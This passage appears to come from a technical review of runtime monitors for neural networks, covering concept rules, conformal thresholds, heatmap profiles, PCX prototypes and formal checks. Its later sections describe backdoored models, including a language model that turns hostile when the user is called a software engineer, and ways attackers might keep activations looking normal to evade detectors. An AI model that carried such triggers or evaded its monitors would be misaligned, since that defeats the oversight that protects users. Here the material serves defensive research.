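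To decide whether to raise an alarm for a whole image, Schwalbe and colleagues average the pixel scores in every window of 33 × 33 pixels, which is about as tall as a typical head in their data, and take the highest average. Taking the highest pixel score would be simpler, but one noisy pixel would be enough to trigger the alarm. A single pixel with a score of 1 among 1,088 zeros gives an average below 0.001, while scores of 1 in half of the window give an average of 0.5. However, averaging also suppresses high scores from a person much smaller than the window.

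### How many errors the alarms caught

The experiments used two detectors trained on MS COCO, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. Mask R-CNN is about three times as large as EfficientDet D1 and more accurate. The table shows the intersection over union between the concept masks and the true masks, using a tuned threshold.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.340 |
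| Arm | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.310 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.150 |

Schwalbe and colleagues counted a pixel as missed if it lay in an annotated person box and the detector gave it a person value of 0.5 or less. The alarm score separated missed pixels from the rest fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet. Many missed pixels show a torso or an empty corner of the box, where the rule has nothing to detect, so the monitor can find only part of each missed person.

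An image counted as faulty if at least half of the pixels in some 33 × 33 window were missed. At this level the AUC was much lower, about 0.63 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.70 for EfficientDet. For EfficientDet, one threshold gave a recall of at least 0.98 and a precision of at least 0.60, while another gave a precision of at least 0.95 but a recall of only about 0.1.

Schwalbe and colleagues call these balances acceptable, but whether a precision of 0.60 is any good depends on how many images were faulty. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the faulty share. They give this share as 27.7%, which appears to be the figure for Mask R-CNN. The evidence is the F10 score, a relative of F1 that gives recall far more weight than precision:

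F10 = 101 · precision · recall / (100 · precision + recall).

An alarm on every image would score 0.975 if 27.7% were faulty, and 0.975 is the best F10 for Mask R-CNN under every version of the rule. For EfficientDet, the best F10 is 0.993 under every version. If that too is the score of a permanent alarm, about 58% of the images were faulty. A higher share is plausible, because EfficientDet is less accurate and received larger images, in which a window of 33 pixels covers a smaller part of the scene. On that assumption, 1,000 images would give roughly these results:

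| EfficientDet monitor | Faulty images caught (of 580) | False alarms (of 420) |
|---|---|---|
| High recall | 568 | 379 |
| High precision | 58 | 3 |
| Alarm on every image | 580 | 420 |

The high-recall setting is barely different from an alarm that is always on. The high-precision setting is more useful because nearly every alarm would indicate a real error, but it misses nine in ten faulty images.

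### What fuzziness and calibration added

The next table compares ordinary and Łukasiewicz logic for the image alarm. The last column uses the threshold that worked best on the test images, so its results are an upper limit.

| Detector | Version | AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | Ordinary logic | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 |
| | Fuzzy | 0.632 | 0.282 | 0.462 |
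| | Fuzzy and calibrated | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 |
| EfficientDet D1 | Ordinary logic | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 |
| | Fuzzy | 0.690 | 0.557 | 0.752 |
| | Fuzzy and calibrated | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 |

Fuzzy logic helps a good deal at the default threshold but hardly at all once the threshold is tuned. It is therefore most useful when an engineer has no labelled images for tuning, or when a tuned threshold doesn't carry over to new conditions. Calibration helps even less. At pixel level, the two together raised the AUC by less than 0.01.

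### The reverse rule

The rule "body parts belong to a person" can only reveal people the detector missed. To find boxes that contain nobody, Schwalbe and colleagues reversed the rule, so that each predicted person's box should contain at least one pixel that shows a body part.

Schwalbe and colleagues counted a box as wrong if annotated people covered less than 20% of it. Only 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were wrong. With calibrated product logic, the AUC was 0.930 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet, which looks much better than the results for missed people. However, the best F1 scores were only 0.250 and 0.080. When 3 boxes in 10,000 are wrong, even a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for those 3 errors. The monitor also did poorly on very small boxes. The researchers suggest using it to select images for people to examine, where many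 false alarms would do less harm than in a moving car.

### What an alarm leaves unexplained

An alarm from the first rule shows where the detector has probably missed a person, but not why. Schwalbe and colleagues looked for reasons themselves by going through the images with the lowest truth values. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew boxes that were too small when an object, or the person's own body, divided the visible figure into parts. It also seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest adding training images of such cases, such as people partly hidden by an object.

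The monitor cannot detect some misses, because the concept models share the detector's internal layers. If these layers barely respond to a person in the dark, the limb masks and the person box can fail together, and the rule holds vacuously. Dankworth and colleagues describe such vacuous compliance in networks that rely on a shortcut.

This also complicates using rules to compare networks. The rule's average truth value over the test images was between 0.991 and 0.994 for Mask R-CNN and between 0.975 and 0.988 for EfficientDet, which matches the order of their accuracy. But a detector with no usable representation of limbs could also score close to 1, so the score means little without a measure of the concept masks' quality.

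The opposite error occurs when the rule is based on too narrow a description of the body. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy can lead to unfair safety guarantees. For example, the reverse rule might flag a correct detection of a person whose limbs are missing or covered by a long coat.

### Later work on such rules

These results date from 2022 and rest on one pair of related rules, two detectors and one dataset. A University of Lübeck thesis proposal describes the method as shown only on "a very small setup". The proposal cites work from 2025, so whether the results hold more widely was still an open question several years later. The proposal contains no results, but it describes a study comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers, general photographs with driving scenes, and different kinds of rules. For each combination, the student would compare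 the number of false alarms with the number of real errors the monitor finds.

Other recent monitors use logical rules for different purposes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns human-readable fuzzy rules about the conditions in which a perception system becomes untrustworthy, such as its surroundings, rather than about concepts inside a network. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) derives rules from the concept labels of training data and looks for scenes that violate them. In its tests, a video clip is anomalous if its true concepts violate a rule. An alarm can therefore be correct because the scene is unusual, even if the network described it perfectly. Schwalbe and colleagues would count that alarm as false.

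### Rules about a sequence of images

Unlike these pedestrian rules, a robot's task often refers to time, as in "pick up the block, then put it in the box". Temporal logic expresses such requirements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Checking them is again difficult because a camera image has no variable named "holding the block".

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic statements through reference images. An engineer supplies one or more pictures of the situation, and a pretrained encoder turns them into target embeddings. The statement holds for a new image if the distance d from its embedding to the nearest target is at most a threshold ε. The robustness, ε − d, measures how clearly the statement holds. For "always", the monitor takes the lowest robustness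 so far, and for "eventually" it takes the highest.

In their example, the gripper should never hold the object, the targets show it empty, and ε is 0.409.

| Frame | Distance to nearest target | Robustness | "Always empty" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | Holds |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | Holds |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | Holds |
| 15 | 0.427 | about −0.02 | Violated |

In frame 15 the gripper has grasped the object, and the monitor raises an alarm. By contrast, the rule "eventually reach the goal" has negative robustness at runtime until the robot reaches its goal, so a negative value only means that the robot has not reached it yet.

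The reference images replace the concept models, so nobody has to label wrists or write captions. But the distance depends on everything the encoder represents, possibly including the table and the lighting. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't yet fully interpret these statements, and that the method relies on the encoder distinguishing the relevant situations.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

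Kapoor and colleagues choose ε either by maximising F1 on labelled runs or by conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses the errors on a set of calibration runs to set a limit that will hold on a new run with a chosen probability. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that the new run could equally well have been one of the calibration runs. Calibrating the monitor by day and using it at night would break this condition.

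The calculation for one statement, such as "at the goal", goes as follows:

1. In each of n calibration runs, find all frames in which the statement is really true, and record the largest distance among them. This is the hardest true frame of the run.
2. Choose an error level α and calculate k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Sort the n recorded distances and set ε to the k-th smallest.

With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37, so ε is the 37th smallest distance. On a new run, the monitor has at least a 90% probability of recognising every frame in which the statement is true.

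The value of this guarantee depends on the statement's role in the rule. If the rule forbids being "near the obstacle", recognising every frame where that statement is true means missing no danger. But if the rule requires the gripper to be empty at all times, recognising every empty frame only prevents false alarms. A large ε could make the monitor mistake a grasped object for an empty gripper, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often this happens. The guarantee also applies to each statement separately, so a rule with two statements at 90% each has a combined guarantee of only 80% unless the engineer calibrates them together.

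The conformal threshold comes with a guarantee, but it isn't always more cautious than the threshold that maximises F1. In a simulated driving task, using the conformal threshold instead raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, but recall for the obstacle fell from 0.94 to 0.92. In a simulated robot arm task, recall for grasping fell from 0.999 to 0.883.

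With the F1 threshold, the monitor reached an average F1 of 0.817 over three simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two monitors that detect unfamiliar embeddings. On real robot recordings it scored 0.813, while the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.390 on the same frames. That comparison covers only five episodes and Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer models. The monitor identified the order of the steps in four of the five episodes and failed in the fifth because the steps were too similar in the embedding space.

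### Certified distances from images

Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, keep the basic statements in physical terms. A typical rule is "the gap in front has been large enough during the last five frames". The monitor receives only images, so a network estimates the safety margin, which is positive when the rule holds. The monitor subtracts an allowance for error from this estimate to get a lower limit, and certifies the situation as safe if that limit is at least 0. With an estimated margin of 0.7 and an allowance of 0.39, the lower limit is 0.31 and the monitor certifies the situation as safe. With an estimate of 0.3 and the same allowance, the limit is -0.09 and the monitor reports "uncertain".

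The allowance is calculated by conformal prediction from calibration episodes whose true distances are known. The rules combine margins only by taking minima and maxima, so if the lower limits on the parts hold, the resulting lower limit on the whole rule holds too. One calibration of the parts therefore covers every rule built from them with "and" and "or". In their experiments, Hoxha and colleagues instead recalculated the allowance for each rule from stored errors, which makes it smaller but restricts the guarantee to that rule.

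In the weaker form of the guarantee, there is at least a 90% probability that the lower limit is correct at one randomly chosen moment of a new episode. In the stronger form, there is at least a 90% probability that it is correct at every moment of the episode. Both forms require the episodes to be exchangeable.

One monitor design estimates the current margins and combines them over time, and a second estimates the combined values directly. In a simulated crossroads, the front gap was always large enough, so an ideal monitor would have certified every moment. For a rule about the last 17 frames, the first design needed an allowance of 2.25 and certified 60.0% of moments, while the second needed 0.56 and certified 87.4%. Under the stronger guarantee, both certified only about 36%.

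They also used traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, rendered as small bird's-eye views so that the monitor did not have to interpret camera images. The table gives the second design's results for three rules about the last five frames.

| Rule truly held | Certified, weaker guarantee | Violations certified as safe | Certified, stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of moments | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
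| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

In the first row, Hoxha and colleagues found that the lower limit was correct at least 90% of the time, as the theory requires, but the monitor still certified almost a third of violations as safe. The weaker guarantee allows this because the rule was violated at only 4% of moments, and the permitted 10% of errors can include many of these. Under the stronger guarantee, the monitor certified no violations as safe in the tests, but for the second rule it certified only 4.3% of moments as safe, although 62% were.

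## Monitors that compare an input's concept profile with known profiles

A rule such as wheels > ears catches only the kinds of error its writer thought of. Another kind of monitor uses no written rules. It evaluates a long list of concept comparisons on each new image, and the results form the image's concept profile. It then checks whether this profile is closer to the profiles of images the network labelled correctly or to those of images it mislabelled. Hu and colleagues built such a monitor for the ResNet18 truck classifier.

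### From one image to a heatmap

The monitor reads all 18 RIVAL10 concepts from ResNet18's embedding, using the fitted map to CLIP. It evaluates con1 > con2 for every pair of concepts and records the results in an 18-by-18 grid, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Hu and colleagues call this grid a semantic heatmap.

The 18 cells on the diagonal compare a concept with itself, so they are always 0. The other 306 form 153 pairs, such as wheels > ears and ears > wheels, in which at most one cell can be 1. If there are no ties, exactly one cell in each pair is 1, and the grid contains the same information as a ranking of the 18 concepts from strongest to weakest, regardless of how far apart the readings are.

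Each cell of a summary heatmap gives the probability that the cell's comparison holds within a group of images. The monitor stores two summary heatmaps for each label the network can return. For "truck", one covers the trucks that the network labelled correctly, and the other covers the cars, ships and other things that it wrongly labelled "truck".

To compare a new image with these summaries, the monitor first turns every probability of at least 0.6 into 1 and every lower one into 0. It then calculates the intersection over union (IoU) as for concept masks, but over the cells that are 1 in each grid. If the IoU with the faulty profile is higher than the IoU with the correct profile, the monitor raises an alarm. Here is a small example with four comparisons instead of 324, for an image whose own values are 1101:

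| Stored profile | Values | 1 in both | 1 in at least one | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1100 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Faulty | 0111 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |

The image is closer to the correct profile, so there is no alarm.

This measure lowers the scores of mixed groups. If between 40% and 60% of a group satisfies a comparison, both of its mirrored cells become 0. A new image still has a 1 in one of them, which enlarges the union but not the intersection. Suppose the image has 153 ones, the faulty profile has only 60 because its images come from many classes, and the correct profile has 140. If the image matches all 60 ones in the faulty profile, its IoU with that profile is 60/153, or 0.39. If it matches 100 of the 140 in the correct profile, its IoU with that profile is 100/193, or 0.52, and the monitor accepts it.

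### Which part of the network made the error

Because the monitor reads the classifier's own embedding, it has the best chance of catching errors that arise in the head. Hu and colleagues estimated how common these errors are by having CLIP label each misclassified image twice, once from the photograph and once from the mapped embedding. They call the mistake an encoder error if CLIP is right only about the photograph, and a head error if it is right both times. In one head error, ResNet18 labelled a ship "dog" although CLIP recognised the ship both times.

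ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images. The method works only on images that CLIP labels correctly, and CLIP correctly labeled 145 of the 163. Hu and colleagues attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

To check the method, they damaged known parts of the network by randomising the weights of a few neurons.

| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
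| None | 61 | 84 |
| All convolutional layers of the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Third of the encoder's four main blocks | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The method located the damage well in the second and third rows. In the last row, it attributed 72% of the errors to an unmodified head, which Hu and colleagues call surprising. This may be because a small shift in the embedding can make the head misclassify an input that CLIP still matches to the right class. A "head error" therefore means that the embedding is still closest to the right caption, which doesn't prove that the head's weights are at fault.

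Hu and colleagues also tried to identify the concepts involved by subtracting the summary heatmap of misclassified trucks from that of correctly classified ones. The average difference over all 324 cells was 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. For encoder errors, ten of the 72 comparisons relevant to trucks differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and eight of these ten involved wheels or text. They infer that the network has particular trouble with trucks whose wheels or lettering are visible.

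The inference rests on very few truck images, 8 with encoder errors and 14 with head errors. A difference of 0.25 for the encoder errors is therefore only two images. Chance alone would make the differences for a group of 8 about 1.3 times as large as for a group of 14, and the observed ratio is 1.5.

### What an attack does to the profile

Hu and colleagues then attacked the network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in repeated small steps to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a set limit. They used an l∞ limit that let each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, change by at most 8. ResNet18's accuracy fell to 0%, and 93.27% of the errors were encoder errors.

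They compared each predicate's satisfaction probability on truck images before and after this attack. They called a predicate robust if its probability changed by at most 0.05, as with long > ears and rectangular > horns. The probabilities of most predicates relevant to trucks, including wheels > tail and metallic > long snout, changed by more, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of non-robust features.

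"Robust" has a narrower meaning here than in the definition by Ilyas and colleagues, which considers the change that harms each feature most. This attack targeted the class label, so a predicate that did not change under it might change under an attack that targets the predicate. A predicate can also change because the attack moves the whole embedding towards another class, regardless of how much the network relies on wheels. Because the probabilities are averages, opposite changes in individual images can cancel out.

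The monitor has to detect a different group of images, namely attacked photographs of other things that the network now labels "truck". Most predicates relevant to trucks hold on these images because the attack has misled the encoder, so a monitor that checked only wheels > ears would pass many of them. Predicates unrelated to trucks reveal the attack. For example, tail > beak usually holds on ordinary truck photographs, although trucks have neither, but the results of such comparisons are more random on attacked images.

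The profile can reveal attacks that no sensible written rule would catch. But the alarm is hard to interpret, because an engineer learns only that the concepts tail, mane and beak rank in an unusual order for a truck.

### How many faulty inputs the monitor caught

For each attack, Hu and colleagues made one attacked version of every test image. They built the profiles from 75% of the images and tested the monitor on the rest. Besides PGD, they used FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, and FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The l2 limit in the fourth row restricts the overall length of the change instead of the change in each colour value.

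| Faulty inputs | Faulty inputs caught | Clean or correct inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l∞ | 67.8% | 79.2% |
| FAB, l∞ | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM, l∞ | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, l2 | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 95.1% |

Hu and colleagues claim about 80% detection accuracy for both attacks and misclassifications. The claim is fair for attacks if results under the l2 limit are excluded: with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the monitor's accuracy would average 79.8% across the three l∞ attacks. The totals don't support the claim for ordinary misclassifications.

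The low figure for the l2 attack doesn't count much against the monitor, because the attack was weak. Both limits were set to 8/255, but for a 224 × 224-pixel image the l∞ limit allows a change about 388 times as large in l2 norm. ResNet18 was still 96.3% accurate under the l2 attack, almost the same as without it. The attacked images therefore had nearly the same profiles as clean ones, and most gave no reason for an alarm.

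Hu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest detection accuracy. They don't mention using a separate set of images to choose it, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

The figure of 16.3% for misclassifications has a further problem, which appears when one looks at the ten predicted classes separately.

| Predicted class | Misclassifications caught | Correct inputs passed |
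|---|---|---|
| Truck | 80.0% | 61.0% |
| Car | 50.0% | 84.6% |
| Plane | 100% | 92.1% |
| Ship | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| Cat | 100% | 93.8% |
| Dog | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| Equine | 50.0% | 7.7% |
| Deer | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| Frog | 66.7% | 71.8% |
| Bird | 100% | 96.1% |
| Reported total | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The monitor caught at least half of the errors in every class, so its rate over all classes can't be 16.3%. Hu and colleagues say the total is low because few images were misclassified, which makes the faulty profiles imprecise. That could explain a low rate in each class, but not a total below all ten class rates. The totals for the attacks closely match the averages of their class rates. Perhaps the total for misclassifications comes from a different calculation, such as one pair of profiles for all classes together, but Hu and colleagues don't describe one.

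If the class rates are right, the monitor caught about 74% of the errors on average and raised false alarms on about 28% of the correctly classified images. For horses and other equines, it rejected more than nine in ten correctly classified images. The detection rates are also very uncertain, because a quarter of 163 errors is only about 41 images, or roughly four per class. The 80% for trucks could be four images out of five.

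### Asking CLIP for a second opinion

Hu and colleagues don't compare the monitor with a simpler one, but their figures allow a comparison. The simplest candidate would run CLIP on the photograph and raise an alarm if its label differed from ResNet18's. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that ResNet18 misclassified, so this check would catch at least 89% of the errors. CLIP's overall accuracy of 98.79% means it made about 60 mistakes on the test set. ResNet18 also misclassified 18 of those images, so the check would raise about 42 false alarms, affecting under 1% of the images ResNet18 classified correctly.

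Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could serve as a detector, but they think running it on every input would take too much computation. Their monitor uses precomputed heatmaps and needs only the linear map at runtime.

A version of the check that needs less computation meets this objection. It takes CLIP's label from the mapped embedding, which requires the linear map and a comparison with ten captions. In each of the 84 head errors, this label was right and ResNet18's was wrong, so the check would catch at least 84 of the 163 errors, or 52%. The experiment with the damaged head gives a rough estimate of how often the check would raise false alarms. Damaging the head doesn't affect the embeddings, and CLIP misclassified only 101 of the 4,672 embeddings in that row, about 2%.

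| Check | Errors caught | Correct inputs with an alarm | CLIP's image encoder at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap monitor, reported total | 16% | 5% | No |
| Heatmap monitor, average of class rates | about 74% | about 28% | No |
| CLIP's label from the mapped embedding | at least 52% | roughly 2% | No |
| CLIP's label from the photograph | at least 89% | under 1% | Yes |

On these figures, the 324 comparisons add little to the detection of ordinary errors. The average of the class rates catches more errors than the label comparison, which takes little compute, but it also raises about fourteen times as many false alarms. Heatmaps could still help an engineer understand an alarm, although Hu and colleagues didn't test this.

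The advantage of using CLIP depends on how well CLIP performs the task. Hu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 14.8% when they changed the brightness of the images. A monitor that ran CLIP on photographs taken at dusk might therefore disagree with a correct classifier most of the time. The heatmap monitor does not run CLIP's image encoder, but its concept directions still come from CLIP.

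All of these results come from one network and one dataset. Each test also used the same kind of attack, or mixture of attacks, that had been used to build the faulty profiles, and none of the attacks was designed to evade the monitor. An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to change the label while keeping the concept ranking ordinary, much as the control attack by Dankworth and colleagues changed labels while satisfying more rules.

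### Profiles of what contributed to the decision

A semantic heatmap shows which concepts are strong in the embedding, but a strong concept may have no effect on the label. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduces prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a method that instead builds profiles from each concept's contribution to the decision.

PCX treats each channel of a layer as one concept and calculates a relevance score for it. A simple way is to multiply the channel's value A at each position p by the gradient of the class score there and add up the results:

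relevance of channel i = Σₚ Aᵢ(p) · ∂score/∂Aᵢ(p)

For a linear head such as ResNet18's, this gives each number in the embedding multiplied by its weight. Dreyer and colleagues prefer a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back one layer at a time, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution to the next layer. They then scale the scores so that their absolute values sum to 1.

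The ship classifier from the discussion of reliance, with score 0.5 × hull + 2 × water, shows what such a profile looks like.

| Photograph | Hull contributes | Water contributes | Profile (hull, water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | 0.6 | 2 | 0.23, 0.77 |
| Empty sea | 0 | 2 | 0, 1 |

To learn what is normal for a class, PCX calculates the profiles ν of the training images and describes them with a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions:

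p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each distribution has a centre μ, a covariance matrix Σ that describes its shape, and a weight λ. Dreyer and colleagues call each one a prototype, because it stands for one typical way the network reaches the label. For example, flamingos standing in water and flamingos seen close up can form two separate prototypes.

For a new image, PCX calculates log p(ν) under the mixture for the predicted class, and a low value marks an outlier. The difference ν − μ from the nearest prototype then shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, water contributed more than usual and the colour red less. This is more useful to an engineer than a ranking of concepts, but the channels have no names. PCX illustrates each channel with example images, and a person has to recognise what the images have in common.

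Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance profiles with activation profiles, which record only how strongly each channel responds. They took eight classes from one family of animals, such as eight breeds of terrier, and tested whether the profiles could identify images from five other classes of the same family. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, in percent.

| Profile | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
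|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Activation times gradient | 70.4 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Mean activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Highest activation | 54.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

Relevance worked much better for all three networks. Part of the advantage may come from the label, because PCX calculates relevance for one class score, and the weights for that class affect the profile.

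In a second test, networks trained on 200 bird species received pictures of unrelated things, such as rooms and textures. PCX averaged 98.0, compared with 92.0 for a monitor that uses only the highest class probability and 87.4 for Energy, which combines all the class scores. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Energy was slightly better than PCX.

Neither test measures how many wrong labels PCX would catch. In the animal test, the network had learned all the breeds, so it may well have labelled many of the "outliers" correctly.

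### When the shortcut is the ordinary case

PCX treats a profile as ordinary if it matches the network's usual behavior, even when that behavior is wrong. The ship classifier relies mostly on water for every ordinary ship at sea, so a profile of 0.23 and 0.77 would lie close to the prototype. PCX would flag the empty sea if its profile lay far enough from the others, but it would not warn the engineer that the classifier relies on water.

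Dreyer and colleagues found real cases of this in networks trained on ImageNet. For the class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. A photograph of a carton without the watermark might therefore be more of an outlier than one with it. In another case, a network had learned from many low-resolution training images to associate blur with ties. It labelled a blurry picture "Windsor tie", and PCX accepted the decision.

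The number of prototypes can also determine whether a shortcut counts as unusual. Some training images for "carton" showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used features of the cats to raise its score for "carton". With few prototypes, these images formed a cluster of outliers. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number, the images got their own prototype, and a monitor would then treat decisions that rely on the cats as normal.

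They recommend that people examine the prototypes before deployment, which is when an engineer would discover the watermark. At runtime, PCX can then automatically check new predictions against the prototypes and report which prototype each prediction belongs to, including any prototype the engineer has marked as a shortcut.

Fitting the prototypes takes a lot of data. A full covariance matrix for 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries, while the bird dataset has about 30 training photos per species. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images. They leave open how to choose the number of prototypes and which directions in the network to treat as concepts.

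*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) later extended the method beyond whole images, applying it to networks that mark flooded areas or detect cars. The method calculates a relevance profile for each mask or box, compares it with the nearest prototype, and labels the prediction as ordinary or an outlier.

Naming the channels would bring PCX closer to the heatmap monitor. In SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues collect the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly, embed them with a model such as CLIP and average the embeddings. They can then search for neurons by caption and sort them by whether they encode valid concepts, spurious concepts or unexpected ones that nobody thought to list.

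### The same comparison without named concepts

Mechanistic anomaly detection does not name concepts. It compares how the network processes a new input with how it processes a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which the network behaves normally, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It aims to catch outputs that arise in an abnormal way, even if nobody can describe what is abnormal.

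*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a simple version. A probe at each layer of a language model returns one number, and together these numbers form a profile x. The method fits a single bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the profiles of trusted examples, then scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the profile were a single number, this would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations.

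The models in this test answered correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a faulty rule of thumb when "Bob" appeared. A detector could therefore succeed by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 32, and a detector based on this distance then did the same or worse on all but one of the datasets they compared. None of the many other detectors they tried worked for every model and task.

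Profiles of activations have another weakness, which is that an attacker can train a network to keep them looking normal. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare how inputs respond to small changes in the network's weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw many slightly altered copies of the network's weights.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example, a number that measures how poorly the copy predicts the right answer.
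3. Do the same for the new input, using the original network's own output in place of the right answer.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted examples, and raise an alarm if the correlation is low.

If a network relies on its wing detector to classify two photographs as aeroplanes, damaging that detector should raise the loss on both. The loss should change differently for an image that the network classifies as an aeroplane because of a planted pattern.

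Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and a trigger in the input sets off. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever the prompt described the user as a software engineer. On this model, the method had an AUC of 0.982, while four detectors based on internal activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761. For image classifiers, they used a rating on which a defence that achieves nothing gets 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the method scored 0.928 and the best earlier defence 0.833. At 0.1%, they scored only 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best rating. Choosing it this way requires labelled attacks, which an engineer may not have.

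The method needs many runs of the network and gradient calculations, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computation. It also needs trusted examples on which the network is right for the right reasons. Correctly labelled photographs of ships at sea would not be enough for the ship classifier, because the network relies on water in all of them and the method would learn to treat that reliance as normal.

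## Checking concept specifications before deployment

Before deployment, an engineer can look for shortcuts such as the ship classifier's reliance on water. They can try to prove that a concept rule holds throughout a region of embeddings, or test the network on inputs where the shortcut would give the wrong label.

### Taking the encoder out of the proof

Mangal and colleagues tried to prove rules such as predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears for ResNet18. Most of the difficulty in such a proof comes from the encoder, which has millions of parameters. Their main theorem removes it from the problem:

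(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (f_head, rep′, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e

The left side means that the classifier f satisfies the rule e on every image in the set B. On the right, f_enc(B) is the set of embeddings the encoder produces from those images, and rep′ is the mapped concept reader, applied directly to an embedding.

The theorem holds because an image affects the rule only through its embedding w. The head calculates the label from w, and the mapped reader calculates every concept strength from w. Each basic statement in Conspec is therefore true for the image exactly when it is true for its embedding, and the same holds for any combination of these statements using "not", "and" and "or". The direct reader runs CLIP on the photograph, so the proof would also have to cover CLIP's image encoder if that reader were used.

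### Searching a box of embeddings

Nobody knows how to describe exactly which embeddings real truck photographs produce. Mangal and colleagues use a box instead, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each of the 512 numbers in the embedding. If a rule holds throughout the box, it holds for every image whose embedding falls inside. To test the truck rule, a solver looks for an embedding w that meets four conditions:

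1. Each number lies within its limits: lᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ uᵢ.
2. The truck score is at least as high as the score of every other class k: (a_truck − a_k) · w + b_truck − b_k ≥ 0.
3. The vector z is the mapped embedding: z = Mw + d.
4. Ears are at least as strong as wheels: cos(z, q_ears) ≥ cos(z, q_wheels).

The first three conditions are linear. So is the fourth, because the length of z appears in both cosines and cancels, as in any comparison of two concept readings:

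z · q_ears/‖q_ears‖ ≥ z · q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖

The whole search is therefore a linear program, which an off-the-shelf solver solved in at most a few seconds per rule. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the rule holds throughout the box. The linear formulation relies on ResNet18's head being a single linear layer. A head with non-linear layers would need a more powerful solver.

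To measure how badly a rule can fail, Mangal and colleagues have the solver maximise the left side of the last inequality minus the right. They call the result the violation, ε. It equals the length of z times the difference between the two cosines, so it can be much larger than any difference between cosines.

### How far the rules held

The boxes were drawn in three ways. The first method draws a box for "truck" that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each number over all images that ResNet18 labels "truck". The second uses only the images that ResNet18 correctly labels "truck". The third groups the images by the pattern of neurons they activate and draws a box around each group, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

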